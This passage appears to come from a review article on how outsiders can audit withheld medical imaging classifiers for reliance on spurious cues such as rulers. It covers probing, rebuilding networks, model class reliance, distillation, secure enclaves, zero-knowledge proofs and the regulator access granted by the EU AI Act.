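Medical embedding services raise the same questions about encoding, with more at stake. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied a Google model that turns chest X-rays into embeddings, which hospitals or researchers can use to build their own disease classifiers. They submitted 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 patients from the public CheXpert collection and compared the results with those of an ordinary network.

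They reduced the embeddings to a few main directions of variation and tested whether groups of patients were distributed differently along them, rather than training a probe for sex or race. Groups differed significantly in 10 of 12 comparisons for Google's model and in four for the ordinary network. Some differences, such as those between men and women, were in directions that mainly captured disease.

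They then trained disease classifiers on the embeddings. Compared with the average over all groups, performance at recognising X-rays with no abnormality was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women, and performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients.

The lower performance is reason enough for a hospital to be cautious, but neither result establishes that the model relies on sex or race. The differences between groups show that the embeddings encode these characteristics, or something correlated with them. The lower performance could come from reliance on them, but also from differences in how ill the patients were, how the X-rays were taken, or how accurate the labels were.

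*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports that on five collections of chest X-rays, the models tested underdiagnosed women and Black patients compared with radiologists, and that the models' embeddings contained a lot of demographic information. Together, these findings make it reasonable to suspect that the models rely on this information, but they don't demonstrate it.

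Glocker and colleagues had considered this gap in another 2023 paper. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* examined whether a disease network must use race to diagnose if its last step can be retrained to predict race. It concluded that this test alone is insufficient. Part of the difference in error rates between groups also disappeared when the test images were corrected for differences in the patients and in how common each disease was.

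### From an embedding to a test of reliance

Somebody who builds a classifier on an embedding service can do better than a probe, because they have the weights of the final step. Let those weights be v. The outsider takes a photograph, makes a second version with a ruler, and submits both. If Δz is the difference between the two embeddings, the ruler changes the classifier's total, before its conversion to a probability, by exactly

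v · Δz

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the second is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 if not. A probe that uses only the second number detects rulers perfectly. If adding a ruler also raises the first number, which mostly describes the lesion, by 0.1, then Δz = (0.1, 1).

One clinic's classifier has the weights (4, 0). It gives no weight to the number that encodes the ruler, yet the ruler raises its total by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, enough to move a score of 0.50 to 0.60. Another clinic's classifier has the weights (4, −0.4). It uses the number that encodes the ruler, but the ruler's two effects cancel, so the score doesn't change. Neither the probe's accuracy nor checking which numbers have nonzero weights would have given the right answer for either clinic.

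The result applies only to the final step tested. For instance, whether Google's model relies on sex or race to detect fluid around the lungs can vary by customer, because each new classifier trained on the model's embeddings has its own weights.

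## Rebuilding the network and studying the copy

A simple predictor is given little besides the suspected cue, so it can't show what a full-sized network does when it can use both the lesion and the ruler. Outsiders can find out by training such a network themselves, following the published recipe of the withheld one. They then have the copy's weights and training images and can query it without limit, so they can check any claim about it. It is harder to establish that their findings also apply to the original.

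### What has to match

The training images matter most because the classifier learns its shortcuts from them. Most outsiders rebuilding a skin classifier use the public ISIC images, where rulers are a weak cue for melanoma. In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) report correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 between rulers and melanoma in two parts of ISIC 2019. They used classifiers to find the rulers, so the correlations are approximate. If about a fifth of the lesions are melanomas and 14% to 20% of the images contain a ruler, rulers are 12 to 16 percentage points more common beside melanomas than beside other lesions, and diagnosing by the ruler alone would give an AUC of 0.56 to 0.58. If rulers were a much better guide in Stanford's photographs, a copy trained on ISIC images could ignore them while the original relied on them.

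The copy also needs to be trained on the same labels as the original. Esteva and colleagues trained their network to distinguish 757 classes of skin disease, then added up the probabilities of the malignant ones. A copy trained only on "benign" and "malignant" has a simpler task and may rely on the ruler more or less than the original does.

The architecture and preprocessing determine what reaches the network and in how much detail. If the original shrinks its images to 299 pixels and the copy uses 600-pixel images, thin tick marks may remain only in the copy's input.

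The random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random parts of training, such as the order of the images, the angle of each rotation and the initial values of any new layer. Papers rarely report it. Even with the same seed, two graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, and the resulting rounding differences can grow during training.

Outsiders often have to simplify as well. DeGrave and colleagues wanted their audit of five skin classifiers to include the winner of a 2020 melanoma contest, which combined 90 networks and ran each on eight versions of every image. They instead trained three networks with the same images and settings. Their copy had an AUC of 0.966, against 0.985 for the winner, so it put more than twice as many pairs of lesions in the wrong order. The researchers expected the two to work in much the same way, but did not present their findings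 as a definitive account of the winner.

### How close DeepDerm is to the 2017 network

DeepDerm is the nearest available stand-in for the Stanford network, but published descriptions of it differ. Daneshjou and colleagues described it in a 2021 preprint as "based on" the algorithm of Esteva and colleagues, and in 2022 wrote that they had used "previously described data and similar parameters". DeGrave and colleagues go further and call it a reproduction with the same architecture and training data as the original.

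| | Stanford network (2017) | DeepDerm |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception v3 | Inception v3 |
| Image sources | 18 online repositories and Stanford's clinics | ISIC, the Edinburgh Dermofit library, open-access web images and two Stanford collections |
| Training labels | 757 disease classes | Benign or malignant |
| Image changes in training | Rotation, crop to the largest upright rectangle, vertical flip | The same |
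| Method for adjusting weights | RMSProp, starting at a learning rate of 0.001 | Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0001 |
| Test images | Lesions with a biopsy result | A random 20% of the mixed collection |

(The settings for RMSProp are also in an online summary of the 2017 paper, *The Dataset*.)

DeGrave and colleagues are probably right that DeepDerm was trained on the same 129,450 images. The image sources match, and Roxana Daneshjou, who led the work on DeepDerm, co-wrote the audit and was in a position to know. But neither team says how many images DeepDerm was trained on, so a reader can't confirm that they were the same. "Based on" is the better description of the training itself, because DeepDerm was trained on a different task by a different method, and its training program drew benign and malignant images equally often.

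DeepDerm's AUC on its own test images was 0.88. The Stanford network's AUCs were all above 0.91, but they were measured on different images, so the gap doesn't show which network is better. The random split could also have inflated DeepDerm's score. Esteva and colleagues took care to keep all photographs of a lesion on the same side of a split, but Daneshjou and colleagues mention no such step. Without it, a network can score well on some test images because it was trained on other photographs of the same lesions.

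Building DeepDerm required access to Stanford's private images. Its makers worked at Stanford and had that access, so they weren't outsiders in the usual sense.

### A ruler test on DeepDerm

Anyone can now run DeepDerm. *Diverse Dermatology Images (Code)* (2022) offers the weights as a free download, and *DDI Dataset Codebase* includes a program that scores any folder of photographs sorted into benign and malignant. An outsider could add a ruler to each of a few hundred photographs, or paint over one already there, and compare DeepDerm's outputs for the original and edited versions.

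Two details of the code could spoil the test. The program scales each photograph so that its shorter side is 299 pixels and keeps only the central square. In a photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, this cuts off an eighth of the picture at each end, so a ruler along one of those edges would never reach the network. The program also compares the network's raw output for "malignant" with a threshold of 0.687 without converting it to a probability. To get a probability, the outsider needs both raw outputs, b for benign and m for malignant:

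p = 1 / (1 + exp(b − m))

If adding a ruler raised DeepDerm's malignancy scores, and adding a neutral strip of the same size did not, that would show that DeepDerm relies on rulers. Because DeepDerm learned from much the same images as the Stanford network, the result would also suggest that those images can lead a network of this design to rely on rulers. This would make Novoa's account considerably more believable but would not prove it. A null result would count against the account less strongly than a positive result would support it, because the Stanford network was trained with different labels and a different method.

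Neither Daneshjou and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues, who studied DeepDerm most closely, report such a test. Someone else may have run one, but the question seems to be open, which is odd because the claim is often repeated and easy to check.

The download also contains three networks that Daneshjou and colleagues trained on DeepDerm's images using methods meant to reduce reliance on the peculiarities of each source. Running the same pairs through DeepDerm and these three networks would show whether the response to rulers persists when the training method changes. If it did, the differences between DeepDerm and the original would matter less.

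### Rulers added to a network trained to rely on them

In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) wanted to remove the kind of bias that the Heidelberg team had found in Moleanalyzer pro. They couldn't rebuild that product without its proprietary training images, so they built a network with a similar weakness. They started with 35,574 ISIC images and removed every image of a benign lesion with a ruler, so that a ruler in a training image always meant cancer. They then duplicated the images of malignant lesions with rulers 18 times, varying each duplicate at random.

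For the test, they superimposed rulers on the Heidelberg team's pictures of 130 lesions. They trained each network six times with different seeds and averaged the results. One of their remedies adds a small second classifier, trained to detect rulers from the embedding, and trains the main network to make that classifier fail.

| Training method | AUC, plain | AUC, with rulers | Right answers, plain | Right answers, with rulers |
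|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.831 | 125 of 130 | 89 of 130 |
| With the best remedy | 0.999 | 0.958 | 125 of 130 | 117 of 130 |

The ordinary network clearly relied on rulers, so a standard design will learn this shortcut if rulers predict the label strongly enough in the training images. The size of the drop is much less informative, because Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei adjusted the number of duplicates to get a drop like the one at Heidelberg. They don't report a ruler test for a network trained on the unaltered ISIC images, which would have been more relevant to Novoa's claim.

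### Coloured patches in benign images

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a shortcut that was already in the data. Of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded from the ISIC archive, 8,973 (46%) showed a coloured patch beside the lesion, but none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. They took VGG16, a standard network design, with weights trained on everyday pictures, and retrained only its final layers on these images.

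They then edited test images by removing or inserting patches. To remove a patch, they used a second network to fill the gap with artificial skin. To insert one, they copied it from a benign image into a malignant one, and discarded results where the patch covered part of the lesion. The classifier labeled a lesion malignant if the predicted probability of malignancy was at least 0.4.

| Edit | Decisions that changed | Effect on accuracy |
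|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign images | 21.1% | Specificity fell from 99.9% to 78.8% |
| Patch inserted into malignant images | 69.5% | Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1% |

Nauta and colleagues in one place describe the 69.5% as a share of the cancers the network had caught before the edit, but their sensitivities show it is a share of all 361 malignant images in this test. After the edit, the network missed about 78% of the cancers it had caught before.

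Their figures also allow an estimate of contribution, which outsiders can rarely get for a withheld network. On the full test set, specificity was 75.0%. It was 99.9% for benign images with patches and 53.7% for those without, so about 46% of the benign test images must have had one. Removing those patches would lower overall specificity to

0.46 × 78.8% + 0.54 × 53.7% ≈ 65%

The patches therefore accounted for about ten percentage points of the network's specificity. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap between 99.9% and 53.7% arose because patches tended to appear beside lesions that were easy to recognise as benign.

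Next, they removed the patches from the training images and trained a second network on the result. Its specificity was 77.5% and its sensitivity 86.8%, compared with 75.0% and 90.2% for the first network. The second network did about as well overall, even though the first had gained about ten points from patches. The accuracy one network gains from a cue is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost if the cue had been absent from the training images.

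The second network could not have learned that patches mean "benign". Removing patches from benign images changed only 0.6% of its decisions, but inserting them into malignant images still changed 33.5%. Filling in the same areas with skin had little effect, so the patches themselves must have been responsible, perhaps because they were unfamiliar. Outsiders can therefore train a copy on images without an object to measure how much of the response to that object comes from something other than a learned shortcut.

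Nauta and colleagues also came across some evidence about rulers. To check that artificial skin had no effect of its own, they used it to fill in random areas of images without patches. The predicted probability of cancer hardly changed in most images, but it dropped in a few where the filled area covered ruler markings. This matches the direction Novoa described, although nobody had deliberately trained this network on skewed rulers. It is only weak evidence, because the researchers noticed these cases while looking through the largest drops and don't report how many rulers they covered without any effect.

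A network that relies on artefacts may still have learned a good deal about lesions. In a later trap-set experiment, Bissoto and colleagues reversed what the artefacts indicated between training and testing, and the networks' AUC averaged 0.58 over ten runs. The same networks reached more than 0.72 when the team replaced everything around the lesion with random noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the picture.

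### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

A copy that outsiders build from the original images and code may be exactly as accurate as the original and still respond differently to a ruler in an image.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, all were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On coarsely pixelated images, average accuracy fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to more than two points. The ordinary test couldn't show which copies would do best on pixelated images. In the same study, networks for detecting eye disease, again identical except for the seed, differed more on photographs from a type of camera not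 used for their training images.

The authors call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the usual test but differ elsewhere. Training selects for low error on images like the training images, where a ruler and a worrying lesion often appear together, so it does little to determine how much the network relies on each.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, for example, tested six ordinary networks on images with and without actual rulers. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was 0.9 percentage points on plain images and 5.7 points on images with rulers. Part of this difference may be because the plain images were so easy that the networks had little room to differ. Even so, someone who had trained only one of the six could have misjudged by several points how much rulers harm the others.

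Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, found that repeated training runs vary in their scores on a particular test set largely because the set is finite, and hardly differ in accuracy on the wider population of similar images. Differences in test scores between copies should therefore matter little to someone who wants to use the network on such images. The finding doesn't help much with a claim about whether the network relies on rulers, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different cues.

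The remedy is to train many copies. If the outsiders have the exact recipe and images, the withheld network is in effect one more copy with an unknown seed. Suppose they train n copies and all of them rely on rulers. With 95% confidence, the share of all possible copies that do so is at least

0.05^(1/n)

For six copies this is 61%, and for 20 it is 86%. If all 20 copies rely on rulers, the original probably does too. But the calculation accounts only for variation between random seeds. If the outsiders' training images differ from the original ones, all 20 copies can be wrong in the same way.

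### The range of reliance among good networks

Training copies shows what the recipe usually produces. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2019) introduces model class reliance, a method for finding the most and the least that any sufficiently accurate model could rely on a cue. The method can sometimes support a conclusion about a withheld model even if its training procedure is unknown.

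They first define the reliance of one model f by its errors. Let e(f) be its average error on the data as they are, and e_switch(f) its average error when each case gets its cue from another case chosen at random, with everything else left alone. Then

MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e(f)

Scrambling the cue leaves the error unchanged at a value of 1 and triples it at a value of 3. This differs from measuring reliance by the change in output, because a ruler can shift every score slightly without causing any errors.

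Next, they choose a class of models, such as all linear formulas, and a reference model f* with very low error. The models that are nearly as good form the set

R(ε) = { f in the class : e(f) ≤ e(f*) + ε }

where ε is the extra error they are willing to accept. Model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest value in this set:

MCR₋(ε) = min MR(f) and MCR₊(ε) = max MR(f), over all f in R(ε)

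In a small example, a clinic has equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and a classifier receives two yes-or-no facts about each photograph: whether the lesion looks suspicious and whether there is a ruler. The presence or absence of a ruler matches the diagnosis 90% of the time in each class, as in the imaginary clinic with 100 photographs. The lesion's appearance matches the diagnosis 90% of the time in each class in one version and 80% in the other. Within each class, the two facts are unrelated.

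| The classifier answers "malignant" if | Error (appearance 90% right) | MR for the ruler | Error (appearance 80% right) | MR for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion looks suspicious | 10% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| There is a ruler | 10% | 5 | 10% | 5 |
| Either is true | 10% | 3 | 15% | 2.3 |
| Both are true | 10% | 3 | 15% | 2.3 |

In the second row, for example, a ruler taken from a random photograph is right half the time, so the error rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%.

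When appearance is 90% right, all four rules are equally accurate and the range is 1 to 5, so we can't tell whether a withheld classifier uses the ruler from knowing that it is right 90% of the time. When appearance is only 80% right and ε is two percentage points, only the ruler rule is accurate enough, and both ends of the range are 5. Any classifier of this kind with an error of 12% or less must rely on the ruler. If ε is five points, the range is 2.3 to 5, which still rules out a classifier that ignores the ruler. If ε is ten points, the range is 1 to 5, which doesn't rule that out.

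Before applying such a range to a withheld network, an outsider has to know that the network meets three conditions. It must belong to the class examined, or behave almost exactly like a member of it. Its error must be low enough to put it in the set, and that error must be measured on images like those used for the calculation. The Stanford network fails the last condition because outsiders have only some of its test images.

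Fisher and colleagues tried the method on COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They used public records from Broward County, Florida, to look for models that predict the score well. Some of these models did not use race or sex, but all of them relied to some extent on age and criminal history. If COMPAS behaves like one of these models, it must rely on age or criminal history too, but its reliance on race and sex remains uncertain.

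For a table of records and a linear formula, standard methods can find the ends of the range or put limits on them. For a deep network, this is much harder. Inception v3 has more than 20 million weights, and the error doesn't vary with them in a way that lets a program know it has found the lowest point. Outsiders can search by training networks to minimise

e(f) + λ × e_switch(f)

where a positive λ favours networks that ignore the cue and a negative one favours networks that depend on it. This also requires a way to give each photograph another photograph's ruler, or lack of one, without changing the lesion.

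The search finds actual networks but may miss some, so the range it finds can be too narrow but not too wide. One accurate network that ignores rulers would refute the claim that every network of that accuracy must use them, but failing to find one wouldn't prove the claim. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's best remedy came close to producing such a network. The resulting network was as accurate as the ordinary one on plain images, and its performance fell much less when rulers appeared. The range may also include networks that ordinary training would almost never produce, so it is best used together with a set of copies trained with the actual recipe.

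### Copies trained on the network's own answers

If outsiders have query access but not the training images, they can make a copy by using the withheld network as a teacher. They submit many images x, store the scores f(x), and train a new network g, the student, to minimise

Σ [ g(x) − f(x) ]²

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Distill-and-Compare* to audit proprietary risk scores, including COMPAS. Their student models were simple enough for a person to see how each input affects the result. They also trained models of the same kind on actual outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffended, and compared these with the students. A difference suggests that the score treats some input differently from what the outcomes would justify.

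They also developed a test for whether the outsiders' data lack important inputs that the original used. The test indicated that the public COMPAS records were probably missing something. If so, an effect the student attributed to age or race may have come from an input it never received. This is also a problem for the COMPAS ranges that Fisher and colleagues calculated from public records of the same defendants.

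With images, nothing is missing in this sense, since teacher and student get the same pixels. But two cues may always appear together in the images that the outsiders submit. Suppose the teacher's score is m + 0.05 × r, where m depends on the lesion and r is 1 if there is a ruler and 0 otherwise. If ink marks appear in exactly the submitted photographs that have rulers, a student with the score m + 0.05 × k, where k is 1 if there is ink and 0 otherwise, will match the teacher perfectly on those photographs without relying on rulers at all.

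Submitting some photographs with only a ruler or only ink would separate the two cues. But an outsider who can do that can test a suspected cue without a student, by comparing the teacher's scores with and without a ruler. A student is more useful for finding cues that nobody suspected. Because outsiders have the student's weights, they can use gradient methods or generate counterfactual images to look for cues, then test any they find on the teacher with pairs of images that differ only in that cue.

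High overall agreement is weak evidence that two networks use the same cues. If the teacher and student agree on 98% of 1,000 photographs, they disagree on 20. If 50 of the photographs have rulers, all 20 disagreements could be among them, and the networks would then disagree on 40% of the images that matter for the claim.

Nauta and colleagues trained two networks that illustrate this in practice, one on images with patches and one on images without. Neither network was trained on the other's outputs, but their malignancy scores had a correlation of 0.96 over the whole test set. The first network relied far more on the patches, and on images that contained them the correlation was only 0.52.

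## Tests and proofs supplied by the owner of the network

The owner of a withheld network can run any test directly on it, but outsiders have to take the owner's word for the result unless it comes in a form they can check. Scientists can disagree widely about what such a check requires, as they did over a breast cancer screening system.

### The dispute over Google's breast screening system

In January 2020 a team led by Scott McKinney of Google Health published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. They reported that their system outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations outside its training data. They did not release the training code because, they said, it depended too heavily on Google's internal tools.

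Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, objected that nobody could check the work. They looked for six training settings for each of the system's three networks. Of these 18 settings, the original paper omitted eight and left one unclear. They asked the team for the code and the trained networks, and for the system's predictions along with the correct labels if it couldn't share the images. At a minimum, they wanted some highly trained, independent investigators to have access to the data and verify the analysis. They considered the paper "a promotion of a closed technology" without such materials.

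In their reply, McKinney and colleagues supplied the missing settings. They said that any researcher could apply for the British images, from the OPTIMAM database, but that they had no right to share the American ones. Most of their code built on software that Google had already released, and they thought the rest was of little use to anyone else. They declined to release the trained system because regulators would probably class it as a medical device, someone might misuse it, and its weights might expose information about patients. They also argued that developing medical technology has to remain financially sustainable.

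An outsider can train a copy of the system with the settings and the British images, or use the predictions, labels and images to split the results by a cue. But testing whether the system relies on that cue requires the trained system itself, or at least a way to query it. McKinney and colleagues' reasons for not handing out the system are much weaker objections to running somebody else's test on it and returning the scores.

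In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version, 1.2, on mammograms of 115,973 British women. It caught 54.1% of the cancers found within 39 months, against 43.7% for the first human reader, with slightly lower specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). This is good evidence about accuracy, but it can't establish what the original networks relied on, because the design had changed since 2020.

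The study also reported that the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. This may be a weakness, but different women were imaged on each machine, so the gap could reflect differences between the women instead. Outsiders can still ask whether the system relies on the machine model.

### An outsider's test on the owner's machines

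The simplest arrangement needs no special technology. For the ruler claim, it could work like this:

1. The outsider and the owner agree on the images, the measure and the result that would count as reliance.
2. The owner fixes the network and publishes a commitment to it.
3. The outsider sends the images in random order, without labels, mixing those with rulers among those without.
4. The owner runs the network and returns a score for each image.
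5. The outsider matches up the pairs and publishes the average difference.

A commitment is a short code that a program computes from the weights and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the weights, and the owner can't later find different weights that produce the same code. If a court or regulator obtains the weights and the random number, it can check that they match the code.

The commitment should also cover the preprocessing and the decision threshold. Kelly and colleagues tried their system at two London screening services without letting it influence decisions about patients. It initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, and after about two weeks they changed the threshold. This changed the system's answer for some images, although the weights stayed the same.

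In this arrangement, the outsider must still trust that the returned scores came from the network the owner committed to. Any conclusion drawn from queries also depends on the tested network being the one in use.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can set aside an enclave, a sealed area with encrypted memory that even the operator of the machine can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for tests in which the owner wants to keep the weights private and the auditor wants to keep the test private. Their procedure has five main steps:

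1. The enclave starts up with software that anyone can inspect and creates a public key for encrypting files and a secret key for decrypting them.
2. The chip signs a statement of which software is running and which public key belongs to it.
3. The owner and the auditor check the signature, then encrypt the network and the test so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave decrypts both files and computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then runs the test.
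5. The enclave releases one overall result, with a signed statement linking it to the two hashes, and this statement goes into a public log.

A user can later send questions to the network in another enclave, which only runs a network with the same hash. This gives the user evidence that the network in use is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, which they compressed to fit. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The figure of 21.7 in their introduction compares the two options without an enclave. They expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors that support enclaves. An image classifier should be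 much easier to test this way, since Inception v3, the design of the Stanford network, has about one three-hundredth as many weights as the language model.

If the network is compressed, the certificate covers only the compressed version. Schnabl and colleagues can certify that this version came from the full network, but the two may still respond differently to a cue. A classifier small enough to run uncompressed avoids this problem.

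Outsiders must also trust the maker of the hardware, which in this prototype was Amazon. Repeating the test on hardware from several makers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also put the weights at greater risk, because a breach of any one enclave is enough to leak them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of a special chip to show that the committed weights turn a stated image into a stated score, without revealing the weights. The network's architecture usually has to be public, because both sides need to write out its arithmetic as equations linking each layer to the next. The owner then produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy these equations, and the outsider runs a short program to check the proof.

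Checking a proof can be far quicker than redoing the arithmetic. Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol. As a small example, let h(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy, and suppose the owner claims that its values at the four points where x and y are 0 or 1 add up to 11.

1. The owner adds up over y only and sends the formula that remains, q(x) = 5x + 3. The outsider confirms that q(0) + q(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
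2. The outsider picks a random number, say 4, and computes q(4) = 23. The owner sends the formula for h(4, y), which is 7y + 8, and the outsider confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 23.
3. The outsider picks another random number, say 5, and gets 7 × 5 + 8 = 43. The owner must now show, from the commitment, that h(4, 5) is 43.

An owner who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 6x + 3. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false and true formulas almost always give different values at a random number. At x = 4 the false formula gives 27 instead of 23, and the owner has to defend another false number in the next step. Actual systems choose random numbers that can be more than 70 digits long, so it is practically impossible for a false claim to pass by luck. Each additional variable doubles the number of terms in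 the sum but adds only one step, so a million terms take about 20 steps. Random masks keep the messages from revealing anything about the weights.

Constructing the proof is the slow part. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), the zkCNN system took 88 seconds to prove one answer from a version of the image classifier VGG16 with 15 million weights. The standard version has about 138 million. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) splits the proof into parts that a computer can construct at the same time.

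| | zkCNN or zkGPT | zkComposer | Checking the zkComposer proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, one image | 67 s | 21 s | About 1 millisecond |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | 148 s | 31 s | 0.27 s |

All these times are from a machine with 192 processor cores. GPT-2, an early language model, needs less than a tenth of a second to produce the same answer without a proof. *Toward Web 4.0* describes a system that proved an answer from a much larger language model, with 13 billion weights, in under 15 minutes.

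A ruler test on 100 pairs of photographs would need 200 proofs, which would take about 70 minutes at 21 seconds per image. A full-sized skin classifier would probably take considerably longer, but the test has to run only once.

The owner may not need to reveal the individual scores. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs that the committed weights reach a stated value on stated public data, without revealing anything else about the weights to the outsider. For the ruler claim, the data could be the 100 pairs and the value the average change in score.

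### Proving an explanation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of proof to explanations. In its example, a bank refuses a loan and wants to give the applicant an explanation that nobody can contest. The bank commits to its network in advance. It computes the explanation with LIME, which fits a simple formula to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and must then prove that it did this correctly.

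The choice of altered copies could affect the explanation, so neither the bank nor the applicant makes it alone. The bank commits to a secret random number, the applicant sends another, and the sum of the two determines the copies. The proof covers the network's answer for each copy and the quality of the fitted formula. Repeating the fitting inside the proof would be slow, so the bank supplies a lower limit on the error that any such formula could achieve and proves that its formula's error is close to that limit.

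The networks were tiny, with 14 to 23 inputs, two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights. With 300 altered copies, a proof took about 1.2 minutes to construct and 0.11 seconds to check. If LIME used 1,000 altered copies of a photograph and each answer took 21 seconds to prove, proving a single explanation would take nearly six hours.

A proof of this kind rules out an invented explanation, but LIME's explanation may still be unfaithful to the network. Yadav and colleagues also note that an owner could train a network to give biased answers whose explanations look harmless, and the proof would still be valid.

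### What a certificate leaves open

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs certify that a particular computation on a fixed network gave a particular result, but choosing the test still requires judgement. Two of the six scale bars in the Heidelberg experiment had no significant effect on specificity, so the manufacturer of Moleanalyzer pro could have tested with only one of those two and obtained a valid certificate of robustness to a scale bar.

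A test can also be misleading if the owner sees the data in advance. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can have a certified accuracy above 99% on test data its owner knew in advance but be less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. To prevent this, they propose that the owner commit to the network before seeing the test data.

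Stanford could commit to a network today and prove how it responds to rulers, but that wouldn't prove it was the network in the 2017 paper. It would help to run the network on the paper's public test images and compare the results with the published ones. If they differed, the network or the preprocessing would probably be wrong. Matching results would be evidence that it was the same network, though another network could conceivably produce the same figures.

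A journal could print a cryptographic commitment to the network's weights with each paper. The commitment would take up one line, reveal nothing about the weights, and let anyone verify years later that a test used the published network.

### Counting rulers in hidden training images

Proofs can also cover training data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the owner commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then choose a function to compute on the committed data, and the owner proves that the result is correct.

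In principle, such a function could count the malignant and benign photographs with and without a ruler. If the owner has no record of which photographs contain rulers, the function would have to include a ruler detector, whose mistakes would affect the counts. At 21 seconds per image, running a detector on all 129,450 of the Stanford team's images would take about a month. A random sample of 1,000 would take about six hours and usually be precise enough.

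The result would hold only for the data the owner committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes owners who forge their data from its guarantees. It also describes an easier case, in which the owner trusts the auditor with the training data. The auditor could then look at a sample of the photographs and count.

### How much a limited number of queries can reveal

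Owners often limit queries because someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the network. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study how to measure one property without learning the rest of the model. The property is the largest difference between any two groups in the model's average output. Their auditor learns only how outputs compare across groups. Up to a constant factor, it needs no more than

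(D + log(4/δ)) / ε

queries, where ε is the allowed error, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and D measures how complicated the comparisons between groups can be. Halving the error doubles this number, whereas with plain random sampling it would quadruple the number of queries. For a deep network, though, D could be so large that the formula is of little practical help.

In the researchers' experiments, the auditor could estimate the difference accurately while several different models remained consistent with the answers. The researchers also extend the method to owners who falsify some answers, provided the chance of a false answer is below one half. They still find a fundamental trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably.

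A difference between groups isn't the same as reliance, but a paired test of reliance can be cheap too. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 0.15, estimating their average to within 0.02 takes

(1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216 pairs

or 432 queries. To three decimal places, the 432 scores contain a little over 500 bytes of information, while the weights of Inception v3 take up more than 80 megabytes. A copy doesn't need to reproduce every weight, but an owner who answers 432 queries is giving away very little. A search for unknown cues is another matter: DeGrave and colleagues used 100,000 queries to explain a single image with KernelSHAP.

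The number of queries needed also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption that the other side must disprove. Suppose 25 pairs give an average score increase of 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The critic could not use this result to disprove a presumption that rulers have no effect, nor could the owner use it to disprove a presumption that they raise scores by at least 0.05. With 216 pairs and the same average, the evidence would count against both presumptions, because it would indicate a real effect smaller than 0.05.

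### What regulators and journals can ask for

The EU AI Act gives regulators much more access than outsiders have. Under Article 74 of the Act as adopted in 2024, the authorities that supervise the market can demand the documentation and the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. An independent body must assess many medical devices before they go on sale, and as a last resort it can obtain the trained model, including its weights.

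These powers would be enough to settle whether a commercial skin classifier relies on rulers, but they are not yet fully in force. The Act's high-risk rules will apply to medical devices no earlier than August 2027, and the European Commission has proposed a further delay. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, which would cover a network like Stanford's if it were never used outside research.

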